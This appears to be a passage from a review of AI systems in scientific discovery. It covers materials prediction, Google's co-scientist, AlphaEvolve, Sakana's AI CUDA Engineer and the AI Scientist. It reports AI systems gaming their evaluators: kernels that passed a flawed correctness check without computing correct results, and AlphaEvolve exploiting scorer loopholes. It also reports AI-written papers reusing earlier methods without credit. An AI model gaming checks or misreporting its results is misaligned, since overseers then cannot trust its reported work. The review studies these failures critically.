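The last three counts differ largely because they measure different things. Szymanski and colleagues defend theirs by arguing that databases of computed crystals can only represent ordered versions, so a partly disordered product still confirms that the target can be made. This is reasonable for testing recipes, but it doesn't show that a material is new, because chemists often already knew the disordered version. The group now classes 42 compounds as either made, by robot or by hand, or inconclusive. For 38 of them, the amended supplement lists earlier reports of the same or a closely related composition.

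Improved fitting software would not have prevented all of these problems. The claim of novelty rested on the database's "theoretical" label and a few other filters, applied before any synthesis began. When the automatic fit was poor and people suspected disorder, they substituted a disordered version of the target and still counted the synthesis as a success. The review *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* still credits the A-Lab with 41 new compounds, despite the correction.

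### What is on GNoME's list

Cheetham and Seshadri, two materials chemists at Santa Barbara, examined GNoME's predictions separately in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024). They read the first 250 of 2,047 entries in a public showcase of the results, then drew ten compounds at random from the full list of 384,870. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful.

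All ten randomly chosen compounds had a counterpart among known structures, usually a more symmetrical one. For example, Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁ looks exotic because hafnium, zirconium and niobium occupy separate positions, but these metals would almost certainly mix, giving the structure of the known compound Zr₄Ir₂N. With a sample of only ten, however, as much as a quarter of the list, or nearly 100,000 entries, could plausibly lack such a counterpart. A compound can also be new while sharing its structure with a known one, as most new inorganic compounds do.

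Cheetham and Seshadri's comparison of symmetries is stronger evidence because it covers the whole list. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME's predictions, which together make up just over a third of the entries, all lack a centre of symmetry. Among the 24 most common types in the experimental catalogue, only one lacks a centre, and it accounts for about 1 per cent of entries. They attribute the difference mainly to the same artificial ordering that Leeman and colleagues found in the A-Lab's targets.

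They also question whether many of the predictions are useful. About 11 per cent of the listed compounds contain radioactive elements such as actinium, technetium or plutonium. Merchant and colleagues had highlighted 528 promising lithium-ion conductors, which might be used in solid batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri object that the examples in that paper contain elements that let lithium move easily but usually break down over much of a battery's voltage range. They describe GNoME's output as a list of proposed compounds, because they call a compound a material only once it shows some function. They do find the overall compositions credible and expect the list to include some new compounds.

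*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of laboratory automation, recommends that each study state whether it reports a design, a synthesised material, a measured property or a confirmed claim. Such a statement would have prevented much of the confusion over the GNoME and A-Lab papers.

### Later tests of predicted compounds

Predicted materials still far outnumber attempts to synthesise them. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) puts the difference at orders of magnitude and finds that automated synthesis has not considerably changed the overall rate of discovery.

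The most informative recent test covers 34 metallic compounds from three large databases, not including GNoME's own list. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, melted the elements together and compared ordered and disordered models for every target. Eight targets formed the predicted structure or another ordered one. Three of the eight were already in the literature, including one that the Materials Project still labelled "theoretical" although it was in the ICSD. Ten other targets formed disordered relatives of the predicted compound. By the strictest standard, the work produced three new compounds.

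The databases also disagreed about stability. Of 31 targets listed in more than one of them, 14 were stable in one and unstable in another. Di Gianluca and colleagues suggest keeping only compounds that are below the hull, unlikely to be disordered and able to withstand small vibrations of their atoms. Eleven of the 34 meet these conditions, including all eight that formed. But the group chose the conditions after seeing the results, so they need to be tested on new compounds.

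A narrower search can do much better. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Gautier and colleagues made 15 of 16 predicted compounds, none previously reported. Gautier's group worked within one well-understood chemical family and chose targets far below the hull.

For their own analysis, Di Gianluca and colleagues instructed the AI model Claude to write code and run refinements, but made the final choice of every structure themselves. They still could not tell order from disorder in three of the products. In two of these, the elements were iron and cobalt, which differ by a single electron. The peaks that would reveal their order are at most 0.04 per cent as strong as the main peak, and better fitting software could not recover them because the measurement did not capture them.

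## Google's AI co-scientist: reproducing an unpublished biological hypothesis

The A-Lab's designers learned only afterwards that chemists already knew many of their compounds. José Penadés and Tiago Costa, two microbiologists at Imperial College London, had a way to avoid this problem when they tested Google's AI co-scientist, a system that takes a research goal in ordinary language and returns a ranked list of hypotheses. They asked it a question whose answer they had just found but not yet published.

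Costa says in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?* that he first asked the system how bacteria begin conjugation, the direct transfer of DNA from one cell to another. The system offered five hypotheses that looked good, but testing even the top one would have taken months. Penadés suggested using a question with a known answer instead.

### The biological puzzle

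A phage is a virus that infects bacteria. It usually has a capsid, a protein shell that holds its DNA, and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. A given tail can generally attach to only one bacterial species, or even one strain.

Bacterial chromosomes also carry short stretches of DNA called phage-inducible chromosomal islands (PICIs). A PICI lies dormant until a phage becomes active in the cell, then spreads in particles built mostly from the phage's proteins. One family of PICIs makes its own capsids and needs only tails from the phage.

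*Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* (He, Patkowski and colleagues, 2025), the team's own report, describes one element of this family in seven species from five genera. That range is wider than expected if the element's capsids took their tails from a phage in the same cell, because those tails should mostly have delivered it to species that the phage already infected.

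The team found that the capsids can leave the cell without tails. In the bacterium *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, the phage that activated the element had short tails of the wrong type, so the bursting cell released tailless capsids that could not infect anything. The researchers mixed these capsids with tails from *E. coli* phages altered to be unable to make capsids. The capsids and tails joined and could carry the element's DNA into other species, depending on the tail.

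### What the system received and how it ranked its ideas

Penadés and Costa gave the system the question and some background that was already public, including a 2023 paper by Penadés's group. Their new results were not public because of a pending patent, according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025).

The co-scientist runs Google's Gemini model in several roles, called agents (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, 2026). One agent drafts hypotheses from the literature, another criticises them using web searches, and a third compares them in simulated debates. Other agents rewrite the promising hypotheses, and the cycle repeats.

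The comparisons produce Elo ratings, as in chess. In the standard form of the system, a hypothesis rated R₁ should beat one rated R₂ with probability 1/(1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)), so a hypothesis with a 200-point lead should win about 76 per cent of the time. After each comparison, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls. But the judge is also a language model, so a high rating means only that the model tended to choose that hypothesis over others.

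Across 203 research goals, the ratings rose as the system ran for longer. This would be better evidence of quality if human experts clearly agreed with the ratings. On 11 goals, experts ranked the co-scientist's output against that of three other models. It came first overall with an average rank of 2.36, but random ranking would give an average of 2.5. Gottweis and colleagues are right that the evaluation is too small for reliable conclusions, given how close those two numbers are.

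### How close the top answer came

The system's top hypothesis was that the capsids widen the range of bacteria they can enter by interacting with the tails of diverse phages. It also suggested examining two proteins, the adaptor and the connector. The team already knew that these proteins determine which tails a capsid can bind. Costa called the result astonishing.

Penadés told the podcast that the answer gave "just the final picture" and that many of the new concepts in the team's paper were absent from it. It did not explain how the capsids came to meet tails from other species. The team had been stuck on this point because for years they had assumed that cells released only complete, infective particles.

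The Live Science headline *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* is therefore an overstatement. The system produced a hypothesis in two days, but the team had spent much of its time on the experiments needed to know that the first idea on the list was right.

### Recall, recombination and inference

The main objection to the result is that Penadés's group had already published a key part of the answer. Their 2023 paper reported that these elements steal phage tails to spread, and the system had that paper. A commenter in the forum discussion *Sparks of original thought*, citing New Scientist, concludes that the system was interpolating from what it had been given. Horizons wrongly presents the most important premise, the use of other viruses' tails, as the finding that the patent kept secret.

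Penadés acknowledged to New Scientist that "everything was already published, but in different bits," and he credits the system with putting the bits together. He also says that the other four hypotheses made sense and that one of them had never occurred to his group.

To judge the objection, it helps to list the premises and ask which were public.

| Premise | Public before the test? | In the system's answer? |
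|---|---|---|
| The elements make their own capsids and need only tails | Yes | Yes |
| Nearly identical elements occur in several species | Yes | It was the question |
| The tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter | Yes | Yes |
| Phages produce spare tails | Yes | No |
| The capsids can use tails from phages of other species | No | Yes, in general terms |
| Cells release capsids that have no tails | No | No |
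| These capsids pick up loose tails outside the cell | No | No |

A system recalls an answer if it repeats one from an existing source. It recombines if the answer follows from premises scattered across different sources. It makes a new inference if the answer goes beyond what the public premises together imply.

The co-scientist is unlikely to have simply recalled the hypothesis, since no known source contained the fifth premise. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) also provides some experimental evidence against recall by comparing the co-scientist with other language models. Seven other systems, including OpenAI's deep research and Google's own Gemini 2.0 Pro, received the same information, and none suggested an interaction between capsids and tails, according to the microbiology blog post *Ay! Ay! Ay!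 A.I* (2026). If that information had stated the answer, at least one of them would probably have repeated it. The comparison is weaker evidence about which system reasons best, because the co-scientist ran for days and the others for minutes.

Recombination fits much better. If the capsids need only a tail, the tail determines the host species, and the elements are in many species, then the elements have probably acquired tails that fit many species. The premises also allow other routes, such as conjugation, so ranking tails first took some judgement. But a substantial new inference would have been one of the last two rows, which the system did not reach. It may even have succeeded by being vague, because not saying where the tails come from avoided the assumption that had misled the team.

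Recombination can still be valuable. King describes how Don Swanson linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, in 1986. Some papers connected fish oil with blood viscosity and others connected blood viscosity with the syndrome, but none connected fish oil with the syndrome. Penadés's group also had all the public premises, several of which it had published, but it still took years to get past its own assumption.

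### Unpublished answers and later papers as tests

An unpublished result works like a temporal holdout, but with less risk that the answer has leaked. *SciPredict*, a benchmark that tests whether models can predict the outcomes of experiments published after March 2025, can include many questions, but like ProjectionBench it cannot rule out earlier preprints. Penadés and Costa could be much surer that their answer had not leaked, because they knew whom they had told.

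The drawback is that the people running the test know the answer. They choose the background information, which can point towards the answer without their noticing, and they decide whether a loosely worded hypothesis counts as a match. Lenat also knew what to look for when he picked out primes among AM's concepts. In a stricter test, someone would write down beforehand what a correct answer must contain, and give the list of hypotheses to a phage biologist who didn't know the result. Marked against the table above, the co-scientist would have got the central idea but missed the mechanism.

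The hypothesis that was new to Penadés allows a prospective test, because nobody knew the answer when the system proposed it. In the podcast, he says that the system suggested looking at conjugation as another way for the elements to spread, and that his group has started work on it. A positive result would be harder to explain away than the original match.

### Drugs for leukaemia and liver fibrosis

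Gottweis and colleagues also had the system look for new uses of existing drugs, which laboratories can test fairly quickly. It searched 78,200 possible pairings of 2,300 approved drugs with 34 types of cancer. For acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, oncologists received the 30 top-ranked candidates and selected five for the first experiments.

The researchers tested drugs on four leukaemia cell lines and on TK6, a non-leukaemia line used as a control because a drug that kills every cell in the dish is not a promising treatment. Gottweis and colleagues report that several drugs and combinations selectively killed leukaemia cells at concentrations patients could plausibly receive. In the version Google released in February 2025, binimetinib, the most potent of the first five drugs, halved the survival of one leukaemia line at about 7 nanomolar.

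Binimetinib already had preclinical evidence for this disease, so the result supports a reasonable suggestion more than it provides a new one. KIRA6, which Google presented as a completely new candidate, also inhibited leukaemia cells. But it is a laboratory compound, so it lacks the safety record that makes repurposing approved drugs attractive. If oncologists choose five candidates out of 30, they also deserve part of the credit for the successes. Gottweis and colleagues call the experiments a viability check and no replacement for preclinical and clinical testing.

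The liver study compared the co-scientist's drug choices with a human's. Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, asked the co-scientist for three drug candidates against fibrosis, the scarring that can lead to cirrhosis, and chose two more himself because they featured prominently in the literature (Google DeepMind, 2026). The experiments in *AI-assisted Drug Re-purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* used organoids, tiny clumps of several types of human liver cell, and image analysis that tracked scarring and toxicity. Peltz's team told PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* that the data in the paper came from a single prompt.

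Two of the system's three drugs helped and neither of Peltz's two did, but five drugs is a small sample. If two of the five work and three are labeled "AI" at random, both working drugs get that label in 3 cases out of 10. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the system chooses better than Peltz, though it is good evidence that the two drugs reduce scarring in organoids.

Their novelty is also in dispute. One of the successful drugs was vorinostat, a cancer drug that blocks enzymes called histone deacetylases. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told New Scientist that the drugs were all well established as antifibrotic and that there was nothing new in the finding. Gottweis and colleagues describe the targets as novel. Both can be partly right if nobody had tried these drugs in this type of organoid, but then only the experiment would be new.

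### Robin and Kosmos

On 19 May 2026, *Nature* published the co-scientist paper alongside one on Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse. Unlike the co-scientist, Robin also analyses the data from certain kinds of experiment and uses them to choose the next one. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) notes that both groups tested largely straightforward hypotheses that a given drug will work for a given disease.

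Robin worked on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in old age. It proposed helping the cells behind the retina to clear debris, and suggested drugs that might do this. People ran the experiments on cultured cells. A compound that blocks an enzyme called ROCK made the cells clear more debris, and Robin proposed a follow-up experiment that measured gene activity. In a second round, it picked ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor that doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. Nature Asia (2026) reports that such treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

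FutureHouse announced in 2025 that nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration. That may be true of the drug, but the idea of blocking ROCK was older. In 2016, Croze and colleagues, who had macular degeneration in mind, reported that blocking ROCK helped the same type of retinal cell, grown from stem cells, to attach, multiply and close wounds. By the standard of the premise table, Robin added a specific drug and a measurement of debris clearance to a target that specialists were already considering.

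Edison Scientific, a FutureHouse spin-off, released Kosmos in November 2025. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a goal, and it spends up to 12 hours reading papers and running analyses, but does no laboratory work. It then writes a report in which each statement cites code or literature, so readers can check each one. Scientists reviewed 102 statements and judged 79.4 per cent accurate.

The reviewers accepted 85.5 per cent of the statements based on data analysis and 82.1 per cent of those based on the literature, but only 57.9 per cent of those that combined findings into an interpretation. The last figure is 11 statements out of 19, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 77 per cent. Still, most of a report's new claims are of this last type, and a reader who trusted them as much as those based on data analysis would be wrong much more often.

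Edison presented seven discoveries from Kosmos. Three of them reproduced findings from preprints or unpublished manuscripts that the system had not opened during its run, and Edison counted the other four as new contributions. One of these four is statistical evidence that higher levels of the enzyme SOD2 may reduce heart scarring in humans. Biologists have known since the 1990s that mice without this enzyme develop heart disease, so Kosmos used human data to extend a known link.

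## AlphaEvolve and the AI CUDA Engineer: results scored by a program

Google's co-scientist used another language model to judge hypotheses, and the real test of a hypothesis took months in a laboratory. In parts of mathematics and computing, an evaluator program can score each candidate solution automatically in place of a human judge, sometimes within seconds. Two systems announced in 2025 depended on evaluator programs. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, presented its AI CUDA Engineer in February and had to correct its headline results within days. Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve in May. Its best-known result is correct, but people dispute how new it was.

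### How the loop works

AlphaEvolve is the successor to FunSearch, the system that produced the bin-packing rule. The user supplies an evaluator and a starting program, which can be crude (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The system puts earlier programs and their scores from a database into a prompt for a language model, which proposes changes to the code. The evaluator then runs and scores the new version. The next round builds on the better programs, though the database also keeps a variety of programs so that the search does not settle too early on one idea.

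For matrix multiplication, the candidates were programs that search for multiplication schemes. The team started from a standard numerical optimiser, which gradually adjusts a scheme's coefficients to reduce its error. The evaluator ran each modified optimiser from several random starting points and scored it on the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. After 15 rounds of changes, the optimiser added noise and penalised coefficients that were not close to whole or half numbers. Novikov and colleagues report improved schemes for 14 combinations of matrix sizes. The best known multiplies two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49.

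### Checking the 48 multiplications

The schoolbook method multiplies two 2 by 2 matrices with eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, by multiplying sums of entries and then adding and subtracting the products. Two of his seven products are (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ and a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂). Their sum is a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂ + a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂. The first and last terms cancel, which leaves a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, the top right entry of the answer. Similar calculations for the other three entries confirm the whole scheme.

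AlphaEvolve's scheme has the same form, with 48 products. There are 256 ways to pair an entry of the first matrix with an entry of the second, and each of the 16 entries in the answer should contain exactly four of these pairs. A checker expands the brackets and checks 16 × 256 = 4,096 coefficients, of which 64 should be 1 and the rest 0. A computer does this almost instantly. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on the forum MaplePrimes, provides worksheets that do it for AlphaEvolve's scheme and several older ones.

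This works only if the numbers are exact. An optimiser calculates with decimals, so a scheme that is off by one part in a billion can look exact. The evaluator avoided this problem by rounding every coefficient to the nearest integer or half-integer.

### Whether 48 was new

Google DeepMind (2025) announced the scheme as an improvement on Strassen's algorithm, "previously known as the best in this setting". Multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices by applying Strassen's algorithm twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. But the forum post points out that Shmuel Winograd published a method in 1968 that needs only 48, and that Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970.

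Winograd's trick works on ordinary numbers. It calculates 3 × 2 + 5 × 7 = 41 by multiplying (3 + 7) by (5 + 2), which gives 70, and then subtracting 3 × 5 and 2 × 7. This takes three multiplications instead of two, but 3 × 5 uses only numbers from a row of the first matrix and 2 × 7 only numbers from a column of the second, so both can be reused for other entries of the product. Multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices this way takes 48 multiplications, with 8 for the rows, 8 for the columns and 32 for the rest.

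Expanding the brackets gives 7 × 5 where the answer needs 5 × 7. The order makes no difference for numbers, but it usually does for matrices, so Winograd's and Waksman's formulas give wrong answers when the entries are themselves matrices. Small schemes are interesting mainly because people can apply them to such entries. A user cuts a large matrix into a 4 by 4 grid of blocks, treats each block as an entry, and uses the scheme again to multiply the blocks. For matrices with 1,024 rows, five levels of this take 49⁵ (about 282 million) multiplications with Strassen's scheme and 48⁵ (about 255 million) with AlphaEvolve's.

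DeepMind's white paper says in a footnote that schemes with fewer than 49 multiplications exist but do not work recursively. Its main text says that finding a scheme of "rank" below 49 had been an open problem for 56 years. Few readers of the news coverage would have known that "rank" is a technical term that excludes Winograd's method.

A more serious challenge comes from Igor Kaporin. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) note in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* that he announced a similar result in a journal article in November 2024. Kaporin's scheme also uses complex numbers and works on blocks.

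| Scheme | Multiplications | Works for | Works on blocks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd, 1968 | 48 | Numbers whose order doesn't matter | No |
| Strassen, 1969, applied twice | 49 | Any numbers | Yes |
| Waksman, 1970 | 46 | As Winograd's, if halving is possible | No |
| DeepMind's AlphaTensor, 2022 | 47 | Arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0 | Yes |
| Kaporin, 2024 | 48 | Complex numbers | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 48 | Complex numbers | Yes |
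| Dumas and colleagues, 2025 | 48 | Any numbers, if halving is possible | Yes |

The white paper's statement that AlphaEvolve was the first method to find such a scheme therefore looks wrong, but AlphaEvolve's scheme still seems to be new. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, report that AlphaEvolve's scheme can be rewritten without complex numbers but Kaporin's cannot. So the two are not versions of each other, and AlphaEvolve cannot simply have copied Kaporin's.

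### What the score left out

The evaluator scored only the number of multiplications, so the search did not favour schemes that were efficient in other ways. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, objected that multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications. Using the scheme on real matrices would therefore take between 50 and 144 real multiplications, depending on how many of the 48 products were complex. The objection was fair to the scheme as published, but Dumas and colleagues resolved it within weeks by finding an equivalent version that uses only ordinary fractions.

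Additions also take time. According to the forum post, AlphaEvolve's scheme had 1,264 additions before any simplification, against 318 in Strassen's. The first version with fractions needed 315 operations besides its 48 multiplications. In October 2026, *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to 204. The best comparable version of Strassen's scheme needs 156. If every operation counts equally, the leading terms of the two schemes' operation counts cross only at about 24 million rows. Converting the matrices to another form first lowers the crossover a great deal but has drawbacks. Real software mostly uses the schoolbook method anyway, according to the forum post, because it makes better use of memory.

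The result was also not a large theoretical advance. Used recursively, the scheme needs about n^2.79 steps, but methods needing about n^2.37 already existed. OpenAI's 2026 work has since reduced the exponent to 9/4.

### Sakana's faulty speed test

The AI CUDA Engineer used a similar loop to speed up kernels, the small programs that perform operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics chip. A language model rewrote the kernels, and a test program checked their output against a trusted version's and timed them. On 20 February 2025 Sakana announced kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as common operations in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

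Sakana had published the kernels, so outsiders could run them. Within about a day, users on X reported that one of the most impressive was really about three times slower than the standard version. Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that Sakana's two rounds of timing had given very different results, which should have made the company suspicious.

Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in how the test program handled memory, which let some kernels pass the correctness check without computing the right answer. Skipping the work made these kernels very fast, so the timing test ranked them near the top. The company apologised, closed the loopholes it had found and said it would revise its paper. Later that year its researchers published robust-kbench, a benchmark that tests kernels under more varied conditions.

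### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

DeepMind's white paper also covered more than 50 problems in mathematics. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of them and beat it in about 20 per cent. Davis complained that the company had stated only the problems on which the system succeeded, and asked for the others, along with the human time, number of attempts and computing power used for each result.

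*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, November 2025) largely met the first of these requests. The team, which included the mathematician Terence Tao, reported all 67 problems it tried, even those it attempted only briefly. AlphaEvolve made small improvements on 23, equalled the best known result on 36 and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months, but that the team needed only a day or two, although it was not expert in many of the fields.

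The 36 ties are hard to interpret. On some problems the known answer may be impossible to beat, and on others the model may have read the answer. For example, one problem asks for small Kakeya sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid that contain a line in every direction. In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve's construction matched a published one almost everywhere. The team had not explicitly given it that paper, but the model could still have seen it in training.

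Human advice also made a large difference. On a related problem about Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve at first found only constructions far from the best known. After the researchers told it what size was achievable, but not how to achieve it, it immediately did much better and eventually matched the known result. Georgiev and colleagues found that experts in a problem's field always got much better results from the system than other users.

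The Kakeya problem also shows a limit of numerical scores. The evaluator tested each construction on a selection of primes p, but the mathematicians wanted a result for infinitely many. In three dimensions, one construction has p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, the formula gives 53 of the grid's 125 points, which matches a direct count. Counting can't prove the formula for every such prime, so the team asked another Google system, Deep Think, for proofs, and had one of them formalized in Lean. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard to formalize and there was no exact formula to compare with the counts, so the mathematicians had to check the proof by hand.

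### How loosely written scorers went wrong

Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the scorer instead of solving the problem. Some loopholes arose because the scorer tested a condition only at selected points when it should hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the scorer tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function (x − 0.1)(x − 0.2) passes at all these points but equals −0.0025 at 0.15. Other loopholes arose where the set-up relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models.

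A scorer with a small flaw may be good enough to check one finished result, but not the thousands of candidates a loop can submit. If it wrongly passes one bad candidate in 1,000 and the loop submits 5,000 bad candidates, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. A candidate that exploits a flaw often gets an unusually high score, so the system keeps it and shows it to the language model as an example to build on. If the scores are also used to train the model, it may learn to look for such flaws in other tasks. This requires no intention to deceive, because the loop selects for high scores however a program gets them.

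The best score for guiding a search may also be a poor test of the final claim. In one of the 67 problems, the aim was to arrange cylinders so that every pair touches. Georgiev and colleagues got better results, faster, by using a score based on the distances between cylinders than by counting the touching pairs, because the distance score also rewards near misses. A near miss is not a solution, so someone has to check the final arrangement separately. The matrix search had a separate check, because the optimiser worked with approximate errors but the finished scheme had to satisfy exact equations. Sakana used one flawed test both to select the kernels and to measure the speeds it announced. The A-Lab's fitting program had a related weakness, because its score depended only on how close the match was.

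### Later systems

Programmers have since built open versions of the loop. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents one that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, which makes it less likely that those results depended on something specific to Google's system. Because the code is open, outsiders can also inspect every part of the process, which Davis could not do with AlphaEvolve.

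People still have to write the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed at most a few hours to set up a problem, but their problems came from the mathematical literature and had precise definitions. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out which rewards led to valid solutions. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the system to code that runs on Google's own chips and computes on encrypted data. The system returns only correct programs with high scores to its database, so the results depend on the same kind of correctness check that failed at Sakana.

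Even a flawless evaluator needs a complete list of earlier results to check whether a result is new. If the list had left out Kaporin's article, the 48-multiplication result would have been wrongly counted as new. Kashani (2026) argues in *QuantumNovelty* that a reported improvement may be a rediscovery, a blend of known results or a real advance, and that telling these apart requires an explicit catalogue of earlier work. Kashani's system for reviewing quantum-computing papers applies fixed rules to such claims, and it caught every overclaim planted in a test. The test covered only the rules and did not show that the system could find the relevant claims in real manuscripts.

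## AI-written research papers: can novelty be checked automatically?

Most fields have no explicit catalogue of earlier results like the one Kashani wants for quantum computing, so systems that write whole research papers search a database of papers, and a language model compares each new idea with the papers found. The best known is the AI Scientist, from Sakana, which also made the AI CUDA Engineer. Given some starting code, it proposes machine learning ideas, runs experiments, writes a paper and reviews it. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, put the cost at less than $15 a paper and the output at hundreds of papers a week, far too many for people to check each idea against the literature.

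### How the AI Scientist decides that an idea is new

The check starts with a prompt instructing the model to be "a harsh critic for novelty". The model writes a query for Semantic Scholar, a free database of research papers, and receives the top ten results with their abstracts. It can refine the query for up to ten rounds, or 100 results in total, and may stop at any point. The prompt instructs it to call the idea novel if it has searched sufficiently and found no paper that overlaps significantly.

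Under this rule, a poor search and a new idea lead to the same verdict. According to the prompt, a query also works best if the model can recall the paper's exact title or authors. The check is therefore weakest for papers unfamiliar to the model, which are the ones the search most needs to find.

An earlier paper may also describe the same idea in different words. Momentum, a standard way to speed up training in machine learning, goes back to a 1964 paper by Boris Polyak, whose title refers only to speeding up the convergence of iteration methods. People also overlook earlier work, and several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős stayed on a list of open problems although solutions were in print. Vague ideas are hard to check for a different reason. A proposal to "adapt training to the difficulty of the data" slightly resembles many abstracts, but the model may find no single paper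 that overlaps enough to reject it as already known.

In an independent test, the search failed even when the wording matched. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, asked the system for ways to make recommendation software use less energy. They supplied two ideas, the system added ten, and it labelled all 12 as novel. These included micro-batching, a well-known training technique that the system had proposed, and e-fold cross-validation, a recent method for testing models that the researchers had supplied. Semantic Scholar listed papers on e-fold cross-validation under exactly that name, but the system then wrote a paper on the method that cited none of them. Beel and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, so their result is out of date as a measure of what models can do.

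A later version of the AI Scientist got a paper through peer review. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team submitted three AI-written papers to a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, after people had picked the most promising outputs at each stage. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-written but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted 70 per cent of its submissions, while the main conference accepted 32 per cent, and the team judged that none of the three papers met the main conference's standard. The scores show that the paper was competent, but they are weak evidence of whether it was new, because reviewers seldom have time to search for an uncredited source.

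### Blind ratings of AI and human ideas

In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford ran a large comparison of human and AI research ideas. They recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, to write one idea each. A pipeline built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics, and a language model rewrote all the ideas in the same style. Seventy-nine researchers then reviewed them without knowing which came from AI. On a ten-point scale, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility.

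The pipeline had an advantage because it could choose from many ideas. It generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates, and ranked the roughly 200 that remained in a tournament, while most of the human writers thought up their idea on the spot.

In a follow-up published in 2025, the Stanford group randomly assigned AI and human ideas to 43 experts to carry out. Each expert spent more than 100 hours and wrote a four-page paper, which other researchers reviewed blind. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure, including novelty. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

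Carrying out an idea cannot change whether someone had it before, so if novelty scores fall afterwards, the reviewers must have been rating something else as well, probably how promising the idea looked. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, found the same confusion in ICLR's reviews from 2022 and 2023, which included separate scores for technical and empirical novelty. Among papers that reviewers agreed were very high or very low in technical novelty, the rating matched the conference's decision to accept or reject the paper in 93.5 per cent of cases. One automated rater, RAG-Novelty, had a correlation of 0.69 with the reviewers' scores, and this barely changed (0.68) when Liu and Zhai gave it search results that belonged to a different paper. It was evidently judging quality from the title and abstract, which matched the reviewers'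 scores because they also partly reflected quality.

### Experts who looked for borrowing

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead told 13 expert researchers to assume that AI-written documents were plagiarised and to look for the sources. The 50 documents comprised ten papers Sakana had showcased, four proposals the Stanford group had published as examples, and 36 new proposals from the Stanford pipeline. A score of 5 meant that the method matched one or two earlier papers step for step, and a 4 meant that much of it came from two or three earlier papers without credit.

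The experts gave 18 of the 50 documents a 4 or 5. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the source papers' authors, who confirmed the borrowing in 12 of the 50 documents, or 24 per cent. These included two of the four Stanford examples and three of Sakana's ten papers. The other seven were among the 36 new proposals, a rate of 19 per cent, so the borrowing was not limited to showcased examples, which might be unusual. The experts considered only two of the 50 documents completely original.

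The pipeline has its own novelty filter, which works much like Sakana's and discards only about 1 per cent of proposals. Every document that scored 5 had passed such a check. The pipeline first retrieves related papers and gives them to the model as inspiration, so some of the borrowed methods may have come straight from the prompt.

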